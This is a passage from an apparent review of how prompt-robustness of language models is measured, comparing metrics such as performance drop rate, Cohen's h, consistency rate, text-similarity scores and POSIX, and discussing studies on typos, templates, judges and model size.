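| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 62.5% | 3.2 points | 1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3 | 74.1% | 74.2% | 4.5 points | 2.8 points |

On the same tasks, the gap was 16.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 19.0 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The larger models were much less sensitive on average, but their gap still reached 8 to 10 points on some tasks.

Voting reduced the gap in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task, but accuracy hardly changed. One would expect this if most errors persist across formats, since a vote can't correct an answer that most formats get wrong. Voronov and colleagues found that voting worked poorly when there were many possible labels, perhaps because the votes then split among several of them.

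### Whether training carries over to new tasks

In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) tested whether robustness learned on some tasks carries over to others. They trained four Llama and Qwen base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from different tasks. The prompt templates included paraphrases and structural changes, so they varied more than the formats in the earlier comparison.

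Training on several templates usually helped, and the simplest methods were often the best. With one template per training batch, the smallest Llama model's score on its worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363, where the score measures overlap with the reference answer from 0 to 1. When a batch contained every template for an example, the templates pulled 57% to 64% of the model's weights in conflicting directions. The gap between the best and worst template was still 40% to 57% of performance for every method.

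One of the methods, PPCL, penalizes differences between the model's output probabilities under different templates. For both Llama models, it produced the smallest differences of any method on validation data from the training tasks. On new tasks it lost this advantage, and for the smaller Llama it was the worst of the methods that used several templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not fully tune PPCL's settings, but the penalty had clearly worked on the training tasks. Zhou and colleagues fitted and tested each correction on different examples of the same task, so they did not test whether a correction learned on one task would help on another.

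## How robustness scores are defined

Researchers judge repairs by different measures, such as the accuracy a repair restores or the gap between the best and worst prompt format. A repair can improve one measure and worsen another, because some measures compare the model's accuracy while others compare its answers, text or probabilities.

### Scores based on accuracy

The most common scores need an answer key. Let $s_o$ be the model's score on the original prompts and $s_p$ its average score on the altered ones, both between 0 and 1. The absolute drop is $s_o - s_p$. It runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the perturbation helps. The performance drop rate (PDR) divides this drop by the original score:

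$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{s_o-s_p}{s_o}=1-\frac{s_p}{s_o}.$$

It can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. The table gives both measures for two invented models, along with the size of Cohen's $h$, a statistical measure.

| Model | Original accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Absolute drop | PDR | Cohen's $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.72 | 8 points | 10% | 0.19 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 8 points | 20% | 0.17 |

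The two models are equally fragile when measured by absolute drop. Model B is twice as fragile as model A when measured by PDR, but model A is slightly more fragile when measured by Cohen's $h$. All three results are valid. The absolute drop matters to a company that pays for every wrong answer, because it counts the extra failures, which are 8 per 100 questions for both models. PDR measures the share of its original success rate that a model has lost.

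PDR is undefined when the original score is zero, because the formula divides by that score. It also treats gains and losses of the same size unequally. Ackerman and colleagues point out that a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 has a PDR of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 has a PDR of −700%. In an average, one such gain would cancel eight such losses.

It matters whether a study calculates PDR once from the benchmark's totals or for each question and then averages, because the original score is rarely zero for a whole benchmark but is zero for any question the model originally got wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a perturbation makes five of the right answers wrong and five of the wrong answers right. The total is unchanged, so the benchmark's PDR is 0. The per-question PDR is 1 for the five answers that became wrong, 0 for the 90 that stayed right or wrong, and undefined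 for the five that became right. If the researchers leave out the undefined cases, as some earlier studies did, the average is 5/95, or 5.3%, which looks like a loss of accuracy only because the calculation omits the gains.

Another accuracy-based score is the range, the highest accuracy under any wording minus the lowest. It lies between 0 and 1 and needs no original prompt, which is convenient when all the wordings are equally natural. But a single odd prompt can determine it. Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025), in *SCORE*, a test suite from NVIDIA, gave nine open models the same questions with ten different prompts. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, a prompt telling the model to "reply with only a single letter" sharply lowered every model's accuracy, possibly by discouraging it from reasoning first. The researchers left this prompt out of their analysis, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro,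 a harder version of MMLU, still varied by 1.3 to 15.2 points depending on the model. Only some of the remaining prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning, so this range reflects more than wording.

The absolute drop and PDR are exact for the questions tested if the perturbation is fixed and decoding is repeatable. Otherwise, random draws and run-to-run variation add noise, which averages out over many questions. The noise doesn't average out in the range, which is never negative and tends to grow as an experimenter adds wordings. If an experimenter ran the same prompt ten times and the scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the best and worst runs would differ by about 3 points on average.

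ReCode's scores, which take the worst result from several draws, and Brittlebench's brittleness score also depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so they don't change when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

### Cohen's h, for benchmarks and for single questions

Cohen's $h$ measures the difference between two proportions after stretching the scale near 0 and 1:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{s_p}-2\arcsin\sqrt{s_o}.$$

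Cohen's $h$ runs from $-\pi$ to $\pi$ and is negative when accuracy falls. Ackerman and colleagues divide it by $\pi$ to get a score between −1 and 1. Swapping the two accuracies changes only the sign, and the score is defined even when the original accuracy is zero. Weights & Biases, a company that makes machine-learning tools, gives similar reasons for using Cohen's $h$ instead of PDR in its Weave library.

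The stretching reflects how precisely a test can measure accuracy. An accuracy $s$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, which is largest at 50% and shrinks toward 0% and 100%. On the stretched scale, the standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ at almost every accuracy, so two changes with the same $h$ are about equally easy to detect. This is why model A's 8-point fall counts for slightly more than model B's.

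How detectable a fall in accuracy is can differ greatly from how much harm it does. Cohen's $h$, which reflects detectability, is the same for a fall from 100% to 80% as for a fall from 80% to 36%, although the first means 20 fewer correct answers per 100 questions and the second means 44 fewer.

By convention, a Cohen's $h$ below 0.2 is "very small", 0.2 to 0.5 is "small", and 0.5 to 0.8 is "medium". Ackerman and colleagues consider such thresholds an advantage over PDR, because an evaluator can decide in advance that a change labeled "small" or larger means the model isn't robust. However, the labels don't account for what the model is used for. Both 8-point losses in the table count as "very small", but a loss of that size might matter in a hospital.

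Ackerman and colleagues apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results, which changes what the score measures. If each question has one altered version, the normalized score is −1 when the answer goes from right to wrong, 1 when it goes from wrong to right, and 0 otherwise. The average is then the change in accuracy, so the stretching would have no effect and Models A and B would both get −0.08.

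The normalized score differs from the plain change in accuracy when each question has several altered versions. If the model answered the original correctly and fails on one version in five, the normalized score is −0.295 instead of −0.2. The average score therefore depends on the number of versions. If the model answers the original correctly and has a 10% chance of failing on each altered version, the expected size of the score is 0.10 with one version, about 0.13 with five, and 0.20 with a very large number. Two models can be compared by this score only if both are tested on the same number of versions per question.

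The researchers also average the absolute values, so that gains and losses don't cancel. With one version per question, this gives the share of answers that flip. Across seven models and three datasets, the signed averages were between 0 and −0.07, and the absolute averages were between 0.04 and 0.18. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Llama3-Instruct with 70 billion parameters had a signed average of −0.04 and an absolute average of 0.15. Losses therefore exceeded gains by 0.04 and the two added up to 0.15, so losses were about 0.095 and gains about 0.055. More than a third of the total change was improvement, which can't be seen from the fall in accuracy from 37% to 33% alone.

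Because the score takes absolute values, any run-to-run variation in either direction adds to it. Ackerman and colleagues used greedy decoding, which limits this problem, but they didn't measure how much variation remained.

### Agreement between answers

A second kind of score compares the answers with one another and needs no answer key. SCORE's consistency rate takes all the answers that a model gave to a question and counts how many pairs agree. With $n$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_n$ to each question in a dataset $Q$, it is

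$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\;\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i(x)=y_j(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The formula printed in the paper counts every pair twice, which would allow a score of 200%, but the accompanying description makes the intended meaning clear. For multiple-choice questions, two answers match if they choose the same option. For mathematics, the scoring software checks whether they are algebraically equivalent, so 1/2 matches 0.5.

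A stricter score is the share of questions that get the same answer for every prompt. If nine of ten prompts produce A and one produces B, 36 of the 45 pairs of answers agree. The question then has a consistency rate of 80%, but it counts as a failure under the stricter score.

Another advantage of the consistency rate is that its expected value doesn't change with the number of prompts. If each new wording independently has a 90% chance of producing A and a 10% chance of producing B, any two answers agree 82% of the time. The chance that all of them agree is about 59% with five wordings and 35% with ten. Readers can therefore compare consistency rates across studies with different numbers of random draws, at least if the draws come from the same rule, but they can't compare the stricter score this way.

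Agreement captures changes in answers that accuracy can miss. In Tran's test of confusable words, for example, roughly fifty answers changed per model. Accuracy would stay the same if 20 of those went from right to wrong, 20 went from wrong to right, and 10 moved from one wrong option to another.

The two kinds of score are still related. If a model gives the same answers to 95% of questions under two prompts, its accuracy can differ by at most 5 percentage points. High agreement therefore guarantees a small drop in accuracy at most, but accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many answers change.

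High agreement doesn't guarantee correct answers. A model that always chooses option C has a consistency rate of 100%, but with four options it is right about a quarter of the time. Nalbandyan and colleagues tested nine models by running one prompt with five random seeds at a temperature of 0.7. Qwen2-7B, the smallest model, had the highest consistency on both multiple-choice benchmarks, at 95.8% and 92.5%, despite its low accuracy.

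Agreement also depends on the number of answer options and the difficulty of the questions. Random guesses agree 25% of the time with four options and 10% of the time with ten. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why every model was less consistent on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, than on AGIEval, which has up to five. On mathematics problems, 85% of answers at the easiest level were identical across seeds, compared with 29.6% at the hardest. A low score on a hard benchmark may therefore mean that the model doesn't know the answers, not that input changes easily disturb it.

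When the perturbation is fixed and decoding is repeatable, a disagreement shows that the wording changed the answer. When the model samples its answers, some pairs disagree even with identical prompts. With the prompt held fixed in the seed test, Llama-3.1-8B had a consistency rate of only 54.4% on MMLU-Pro, although its accuracy varied by just 2.3 points. An evaluator who changed the prompt and the seed together could wrongly attribute all the disagreement to the prompt. Nalbandyan and colleagues avoid this by testing prompts and seeds separately.

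When the answer options are reordered, a model's answers have to be compared by content rather than by letter, because a model that answers B both times has changed its answer if B now stands for something else.

### Comparing generated text

Summaries and advice rarely match word for word, so a score for open-ended text needs some measure of how different two outputs are. Word error rate (WER) counts the edits that turn one text into the other:

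$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{\text{substitutions}+\text{deletions}+\text{insertions}}{\text{number of words in the original output}}.$$

It is 0 for identical texts and can exceed 1 if the new output is much longer. ROUGE measures the overlap in words or word sequences, from 0 for none to 1 for complete overlap. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, is often the share of one text's words that also occur in the other.

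Both can badly misjudge meaning. Suppose a model's original output is "The drug is safe for children", and two altered prompts produce these outputs:

| New output | WER | ROUGE-1 | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The drug is not safe for children" | 0.17 | 1.00 | No |
| "Children can safely take this drug" | 1.00 | 0.33 | Yes |

The dangerous change has a nearly perfect WER and a perfect ROUGE-1 score because it keeps all six original words, while the harmless rewording scores as if it were a completely different answer.

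BERTScore handles synonyms better because it compares embeddings from a language model instead of the words themselves. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the correct summary is "It is fall." BERTScore is 0.98 for "It is autumn." and 0.93 for "It is summer.", while simple word overlap scores the two equally. BERTScore ranks them correctly, but the gap is so narrow that averaging over many outputs could almost hide a few serious errors.

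A language model can also judge whether two outputs are equivalent. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, scores an altered response 1 if a judge model finds the same core facts and constraints as in the base response, 0.5 if it finds a partial match, and 0 otherwise. A competent judge would catch the added "not". However, the judge's errors affect the score, and changing the judge can change the score even if the model under test stays the same.

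The choice of base response also matters when decoding is random. Suppose a model gives answer A in 90% of runs and answer B in the rest, whatever the wording. About 90% of the altered responses will match the base response if it is A, but only about 10% will if it is B. Comparing several original outputs with every altered one, as in Rauba and colleagues' permutation test, avoids this dependence on a single run.

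These scores don't measure whether a model's outputs are true. A model that tells every user, in the same words, that a dangerous drug is safe has perfectly stable outputs.

### Amazon's fmeval

Amazon's open-source library fmeval shows how these choices combine in a working tool. Its "semantic robustness" test applies one of three random perturbations: typos from neighbouring keys, random capital letters, or spaces added and removed at random. It generates $P$ altered versions of each prompt and calculates

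$$\Delta s=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\,|s-\bar s_i|,$$

where $s$ is the score of the original output and $\bar s_i$ the score of the output for version $i$. The library then averages $\Delta s$ over the dataset. A value of 0 means no measured change, and if the scores lie between 0 and 1, so does $\Delta s$.

For classification, $s$ is 1 or 0, and $\Delta s$ becomes the average share of altered versions that flip the answer between right and wrong. For summaries, $s$ is ROUGE, BERTScore or a similar measure, which here compares each output with a reference summary written in advance. The clean and altered summaries are not compared with each other, so $\Delta s$ is 0 when they overlap equally well with the reference, even if they contain different facts. fmeval compares the two outputs directly only for open-ended text, which has no reference, and it then uses WER in place of the difference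 in scores.

The paper includes a sample report for an anonymous model that did very badly on three question sets. Exact match is 1 only if the output equals the reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words and penalizes extra ones. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Dataset | Exact match | $\Delta$ exact match | F1 | $\Delta$ F1 | $\Delta$ F1 as share of F1 |
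|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 128% |
| Natural Questions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.054 | 64% |
| TriviaQA | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 57% |

The model gets a perfect robustness score under exact match on two of the datasets because its answers never matched the reference, with or without typos. F1 shows that its answers did change. The model tended to repeat the question in its response, which explains why none of its answers matched exactly.

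The BoolQ row shows two problems with ratios. The relative change in exact match is undefined because the original score is 0. The relative change in F1 is 128%, but a model can't lose more than its whole score, so some answers must have gained F1 under perturbation. $\Delta s$ treats those gains as instability because it uses absolute values.

AWS's *Review a model model evaluation job in Amazon Bedrock*, a guide to reports from Amazon's hosted evaluation service, uses a ratio of this kind. It defines robustness in question answering as the change in F1 divided by F1, times 100. The service makes about five altered versions of each prompt, mixing random changes with fixed ones such as lowercasing and writing numbers as words. The score is therefore an average over several rules and doesn't show which of them caused a change. Lower scores mean greater robustness, the reverse of LatticeFlow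 AI's system.

Absolute and relative scores also diverged in Schwöbel and colleagues' comparison of seven models, which used 100 questions from each dataset. The more accurate models tended to have larger $\Delta s$, as expected when inaccurate models' scores have little room to fall. Yet one of the more accurate models had the smallest change relative to its score on almost every measure.

Run-to-run variation is a more serious problem for $\Delta s$, because absolute differences don't cancel. If a model samples its answers and solves a question 80% of the time regardless of wording, an original and an altered run differ in correctness with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. The expected $\Delta s$ is therefore 0.32 even though the perturbation has no effect. Testing more altered versions would make the estimate more precise but leave its expected value at 0.32.

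The formula in the fmeval paper uses a single output for the original prompt, and the paper describes no adjustment for nondeterministic models. The Bedrock guide doesn't mention repeating the original prompt either. The library may have changed since the paper appeared, so users should check whether their version makes such an adjustment. If it doesn't, they can calculate $\Delta s$ between repeated runs of the original prompt as a baseline, and repeat the altered prompts too. In this example the baseline would also be 0.32, so users would correctly attribute none of the difference to the perturbation.

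The sample report suggests that such a baseline might matter. It gives the model's clean F1 on BoolQ as 0.092 in the accuracy section and 0.075 in the robustness section. The two tests may have used different questions, or the model may have answered the same questions differently.

Anyone can still run the fmeval library separately or use the evaluations in Bedrock, but SageMaker Clarify, one of the services built on fmeval, has been closed to new customers since July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*.

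### Scores based on probabilities

When a perturbation shifts a model's probabilities but leaves its text the same, only the probabilities themselves can reveal the change.

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that measures how much the probability of a response changes when a different wording replaces the prompt that produced it. For a set of $N$ equivalent prompts $x_1,\dots,x_N$ with responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$, the index is

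$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\big|\ln P(y_j\mid x_i)-\ln P(y_j\mid x_j)\big|}{L_j},$$

where $L_j$ is the number of tokens in $y_j$ and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different prompts. Averaging $\psi$ over a dataset gives the model's POSIX score. It is 0 if every response is equally likely under every wording, and it has no upper limit. Dividing by $L_j$ allows comparisons between responses of different lengths.

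Rauba and colleagues applied the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) to similarity scores, but it can also compare the next-token probabilities after the original and altered prompts. The formula is the same, except that the sums run over all tokens in the vocabulary. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, for distributions with no token in common. Unlike POSIX, it accounts for tokens the model didn't choose.

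The table shows two invented examples in which the model answers with one token, either A or B, under greedy decoding.

| Probability of A, original prompt | Probability of A, altered prompt | Answers | POSIX index $\psi$ | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | A and A | 0.55 | 0.119 |
| 55% | 45% | A and B | 0.20 | 0.005 |

In the top row, the answer stays the same, so accuracy, agreement and text comparison all show no change. Both probability scores reflect the model's shift from near certainty to near indifference, which leaves it close enough to the boundary that one more typo could change its answer. In the bottom row, the answer flips, but both scores are smaller because the model had almost no preference to begin with. The probability scores measure how much a perturbation shifts the model's probabilities, while agreement measures only whether the answer changes. A model with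 a low POSIX score can therefore change its visible answer more often than a model with a high one.

Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, template changes produced the highest score for every model, between 0.81 and 1.67. Spelling errors produced scores between 0.07 and 0.53. On open-ended instructions, paraphrases produced the highest score for six of the eight models. Adding even one worked example to the prompt almost always lowered the score.

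The high scores for templates may partly reflect the format of the answer. POSIX uses the probability of an exact string. If one template leads the model to write "B" and another leads it to write "(B)", each string can be very unlikely under the other template, although the answer is the same. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities, and count this as sensitivity. That may well be right when a program reads the output, though a person wouldn't notice a difference.

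Averaging the change in log-probability over a long output can hide a large change at one token. Suppose an altered prompt makes one crucial token in a fixed 100-token response 100 times less likely without affecting the rest. That token contributes $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, but dividing by the length reduces this to 0.046. A next-token divergence avoids this dilution but covers only one position. To compare later positions, an evaluator has to feed the model the same continuation after both prompts. Otherwise, a difference could come from words the model has already written.

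With a fixed perturbation, these scores need only one calculation per prompt and response, apart from small numerical differences between runs. Sampling doesn't affect the next-token probabilities, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence for the first token has no sampling noise. Sampling can affect POSIX, however, by changing which responses enter the formula. With a random perturbation, both scores need an average over draws. Neither score can be negative, so shifts in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A high average therefore doesn't show whether typos shift the model's probabilities in a consistent direction or in different directions.

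These scores don't depend on the answer key either. A model that assigns 99% probability to a wrong answer under every wording has a POSIX score of almost 0.

The main practical obstacle is access to the model's probabilities. POSIX needs the probability of a given response under a prompt that didn't produce it, and the full divergence needs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Anyone who runs an open model can calculate both. Schwöbel and colleagues note that many closed systems don't return the probability of an input text, which rules out POSIX. If such a system uses sampled decoding, an evaluator can still estimate the probabilities of short answers by running each prompt many times. A few dozen runs per prompt would usually be enough to distinguish 95% from 55%. This doesn't work for long responses, because almost every sampled text may be unique.

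## Comparing robustness between models and studies

Two robustness scores computed with the same formula may not be comparable, because they also depend on how the researchers altered the prompts, ran the models and read the answers.

### What has to match

Tran's complaint about differing versions of "typos" applies to other perturbations too. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) uses "noise" to mean punctuation marks or digits inserted at random, as in "Fra!nce". *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean replacing spaces with another character or adding random strings around the prompt. A model that copes with one kind of noise can still fail under the other. In Brittlebench, for example, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than twice as much accuracy under padding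 as under any word-level change.

Measured robustness also depends on the intensity of the perturbations. Ayadi and colleagues applied 15 perturbations to trivia questions at intensities of 4 and 16, roughly the number of edits per prompt. The table gives the average accuracy of four base models and the PDRs calculated from it.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Intensity 4 | Intensity 16 | PDR at 4 | PDR at 16 |
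|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 33.8% | 19.2% | 7.8% | 43% | 77% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 54.9% | 38.4% | 18.9% | 30% | 66% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 69.1% | 51.9% | 28.3% | 25% | 59% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 72.8% | 70.6% | 50.3% | 3% | 31% |

At intensity 4, the 8B model loses about eight times as many points as the 70B model (17.2 against 2.2). At intensity 16, it loses less than twice as many (40.8 against 22.5), so there is no simple way to convert the result at one intensity into the result at the other. A fixed number of edits also disturbs a ten-word question far more than a long passage, so these results can't be compared directly with those of a study that sets a typo rate per character.

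At intensity 4 in the table, the 1B model loses fewer points than the 8B model (14.6 against 17.2), but its clean accuracy is lower, so it loses a much larger share of its original score.

Scores that require the same answer to every prompt fall as the number of prompts grows, so a model will usually look less robust with 24 prompts than with five. Running the same prompt more times has the same effect. When Nalbandyan and colleagues ran one prompt with five seeds on MMLU-Pro, 83.3% of the pairs of answers from Llama-3.1-405B agreed, but only 73.4% of the questions got the same answer all five times.

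Measured robustness depends on the decoding method because greedy decoding can hide or exaggerate a change in probabilities. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a perturbation lowers the probability of the correct one from 90% to 60%. Accuracy falls by 30 points with sampled decoding but doesn't change with greedy decoding.

Finally, the scoring software has to recognize answers equally well in both studies. If a model gets 80% of the questions right with and without a perturbation, but the software misses one in ten of its correct answers to the altered prompts, the measured accuracy falls to 72%. This scoring error alone produces a PDR of 10%.

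### Whether robustness is a property of its own

Comparing models by robustness makes most sense if robustness is a trait that differs between models. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness mostly follows from how well a model does the task. They tested nine open models on six datasets, ranging from IMDB film reviews, which models classify as positive or negative, to GPQA's graduate-level questions. Each model answered 100 questions per dataset in 24 configurations, which combined two paraphrased templates, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions, and temperatures of 0.2 and 0.6. A model counted as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24 configurations.

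Across model-dataset combinations, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. The regression line had a slope of 1.05, so 10 more points of accuracy typically came with about 10 more points of robustness.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare measured robustness with a random baseline, the chance that a model would succeed in every configuration if each success were independent. For a model with accuracy $s$, the baseline is $s^{24}$. On IMDB, where accuracy was 95% to 97%, the baseline was 33% to 54%, while measured robustness was 81% to 94%. Below about 80% accuracy, the baseline is practically zero.

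This baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that all questions are equally hard. If a model always answers the same 80% of questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, its robustness is 100%, against a baseline of 0.5%. Any dataset that mixes easy and hard questions will produce a gap like this, so the gap doesn't show that mastering a task makes a model robust.

Part of the correlation also follows from arithmetic. Two answers to a question can differ only if at least one of them is wrong. If every configuration has 97% accuracy, any two must agree on at least 94% of the questions. At 45%, the average accuracy on GPQA, there is no such guarantee.

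But low accuracy doesn't always go with low robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also use published results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables, which defines robustness as 1 minus the average range of a question's scores. Across its 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and robustness is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions but −0.11 on FinQA, which has financial questions. The least accurate model on FinQA, Llama 3.1 8B, got 4% right and had the highest robustness, 63%. A question that a model always gets wrong has a range of zero, so it counts as perfectly robust. Without this model, the FinQA correlation is 0.61.

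Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 56%, although their accuracies were within a point of each other. The gap in robustness is more than three times its standard error, even with only 100 questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge the difference but consider such effects modest compared with the overall trend. In the 41-model typo study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had similar accuracy without typos, but typos reduced Llama's accuracy about five times as much. Conversely, Nalbandyan and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B and Llama-3.1-70B were about equally consistent across prompts on MMLU-Pro (72.0% and 70.8%), although the newer model was 6.6 points more accurate.

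The paper also claims that different perturbations act as largely interchangeable noise. An analysis of variance supports this in one sense, since about 70% of its tests found no significant effect and the largest effect explained only 0.5% of the variance in single answers. That largest effect came from the noise conditions on RewardBench, a test of judging which response is better. But the published sums of squares imply that average accuracy varied between these conditions with a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is as large as many of the losses that robustness studies report. The analysis also compares averages, so it would miss a perturbation that flips many answers in both directions.

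None of the perturbations was a typo, and studies that include typos find clear differences between types of perturbation. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on French text and found that high-intensity keyboard typos caused the largest drop for every model; these drops ranged from 0.89 to 4.02 points. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports losses of up to 10.0 points from errors in the letters within Korean syllables, while deleting spaces left accuracy close to its level on unmodified text. For LLaMA-3-8B at intensity 16, Ayadi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 15.6 points, apparently across their 15 perturbations, whereas chance alone would produce about 1.4 points with 1,000 questions.

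Studies disagree partly because they define robustness differently. *LANTERN* (2026), another typo benchmark, found that accuracy fell steadily on MMLU as typos increased but showed no clear trend on GPQA. The models therefore look robust on GPQA when robustness is measured by accuracy drop, but Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found GPQA the least robust dataset when measured by agreement. Both can be true if models often guess on hard questions, since new wording then changes the guess without changing how often it is right.

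The two sides also differ in what they compare: a correlation across six datasets mainly reflects how hard the datasets are, whereas someone choosing a model compares several models on one task. Neither difference explains the gpt-oss result, which used one definition, one dataset and the same set of perturbations. Task difficulty is a good guide to how consistent models will be in general, but it can't replace testing two candidates directly. Even on IMDB, 6% to 19% of the reviews got a different answer in at least one configuration. Some of those changes may have come from sampling, because every configuration used a temperature above zero and the study had no baseline from repeated runs of the same prompt.

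### How much sensitivity comes from the scoring

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection, that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates per benchmark and greedy decoding, and scored the models in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities of the answer options. In the alternative method, the model wrote its answer and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether it matched the reference.

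The rigid method suits some of these templates poorly. One specifies the reply "I have chosen option [choice]", so the probability of a bare letter as the first word is weak evidence of which option the model would choose.

Changing the scoring method had a large effect. On the ARC-Challenge science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper also reports a 17-point range for the judged scores, but this must be an error, because 12 values with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't span more than about 2.5 points. The effect also appeared in an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose standard deviation fell from 14.1 points to 1.8.

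Model rankings also became more stable, though not everywhere. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the MATH benchmark, where the scoring software recognizes equivalent expressions, the correlation across all seven models was 0.96 even without a judge. The problem is therefore poor answer matching, and a judge is only one way to fix it.

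Individual answers were still quite sensitive to the template. Human annotators checked 50 questions per benchmark, each answered by one model under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. The share was 12% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, and 48% on GPQA. Hua and colleagues emphasize the other 73% and conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness. That is a fair description of the average scores, but a user who asks a question once may get a right or wrong answer depending on the template. The experiment changed only the templates, so it doesn't show how much of the damage from typos is an artefact.

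Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) reply in *JudgeSense* that judges are themselves sensitive to wording. They tested 25 judges on 880 items. Each judge received every item with two differently worded instructions, and received each version twice, so the researchers could subtract the disagreement that occurred even when the wording stayed the same. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the effect exceeded the researchers' preset threshold for practical importance. The effect was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest.

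*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests the same conclusion, but with much less data. A new prompt reversed the majority preference in 5 of 20 cases, but the cases came from only ten questions, and the new prompt also added step-by-step instructions.

This reply weakens the case for judges more than it weakens the main finding about rigid scoring. Checking an answer against a reference is easier than rating coherence, and Hua and colleagues got nearly the same results with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was both a judge and one of the models tested. Its standard deviation was 2.0 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them, so most of its apparent sensitivity came from the judge.

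### Model size under a common set of perturbations

Testing many models with the same code removes several of these mismatches. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, compared 11 models on four office tasks: summarizing support cases, summarizing chats, answering questions from documents, and extracting details into a form. GPT-4.1 generated the material from 420 IT problems.

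The researchers used five groups of perturbations. They made general edits to spelling, spacing, punctuation, capitals, tone or phrasing, moved parts of the prompt, asked for a different output format, translated the prompt, or mixed languages. A judge compared the outputs for the original and altered prompts and, if their content differed, rated the quality of both. Form-filling used exact matching instead of quality ratings. The score is 100 minus the percentage of pairs in which both content and quality changed, so improvements also lower a model's score. The researchers also submitted the original prompt twice as a baseline and repeated everything five times.

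The table gives some of the results. The last column is the baseline minus the score for general edits.

| Model | Overall score | Same prompt twice | General edits | Loss from general edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 90.7 | 2.6 |
| GPT 4.1 | 90.2 | 95.3 | 90.1 | 5.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 | 98.3 | 92.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT 5 Mini | 88.6 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 5.9 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 87.3 | 93.5 | 88.2 | 5.3 |
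| Gemma 3 12B | 79.5 | 95.3 | 82.9 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 92.8 | 76.2 | 16.7 |

Ministral 3 8B has the best score for general edits, but its output also varies least when the prompt is unchanged. Subtracting this baseline variation puts GPT 5.2 ahead. The correction is rough because it leaves out how much the answers to the altered prompts vary among themselves.

For most models, the overall score matches the average of all six columns in the full results, including the same-prompt baseline, which is not a perturbation. Including it favors models that give consistent outputs when the same prompt is repeated. Without the baseline, Ministral and GPT 5 Mini both average 87.5.

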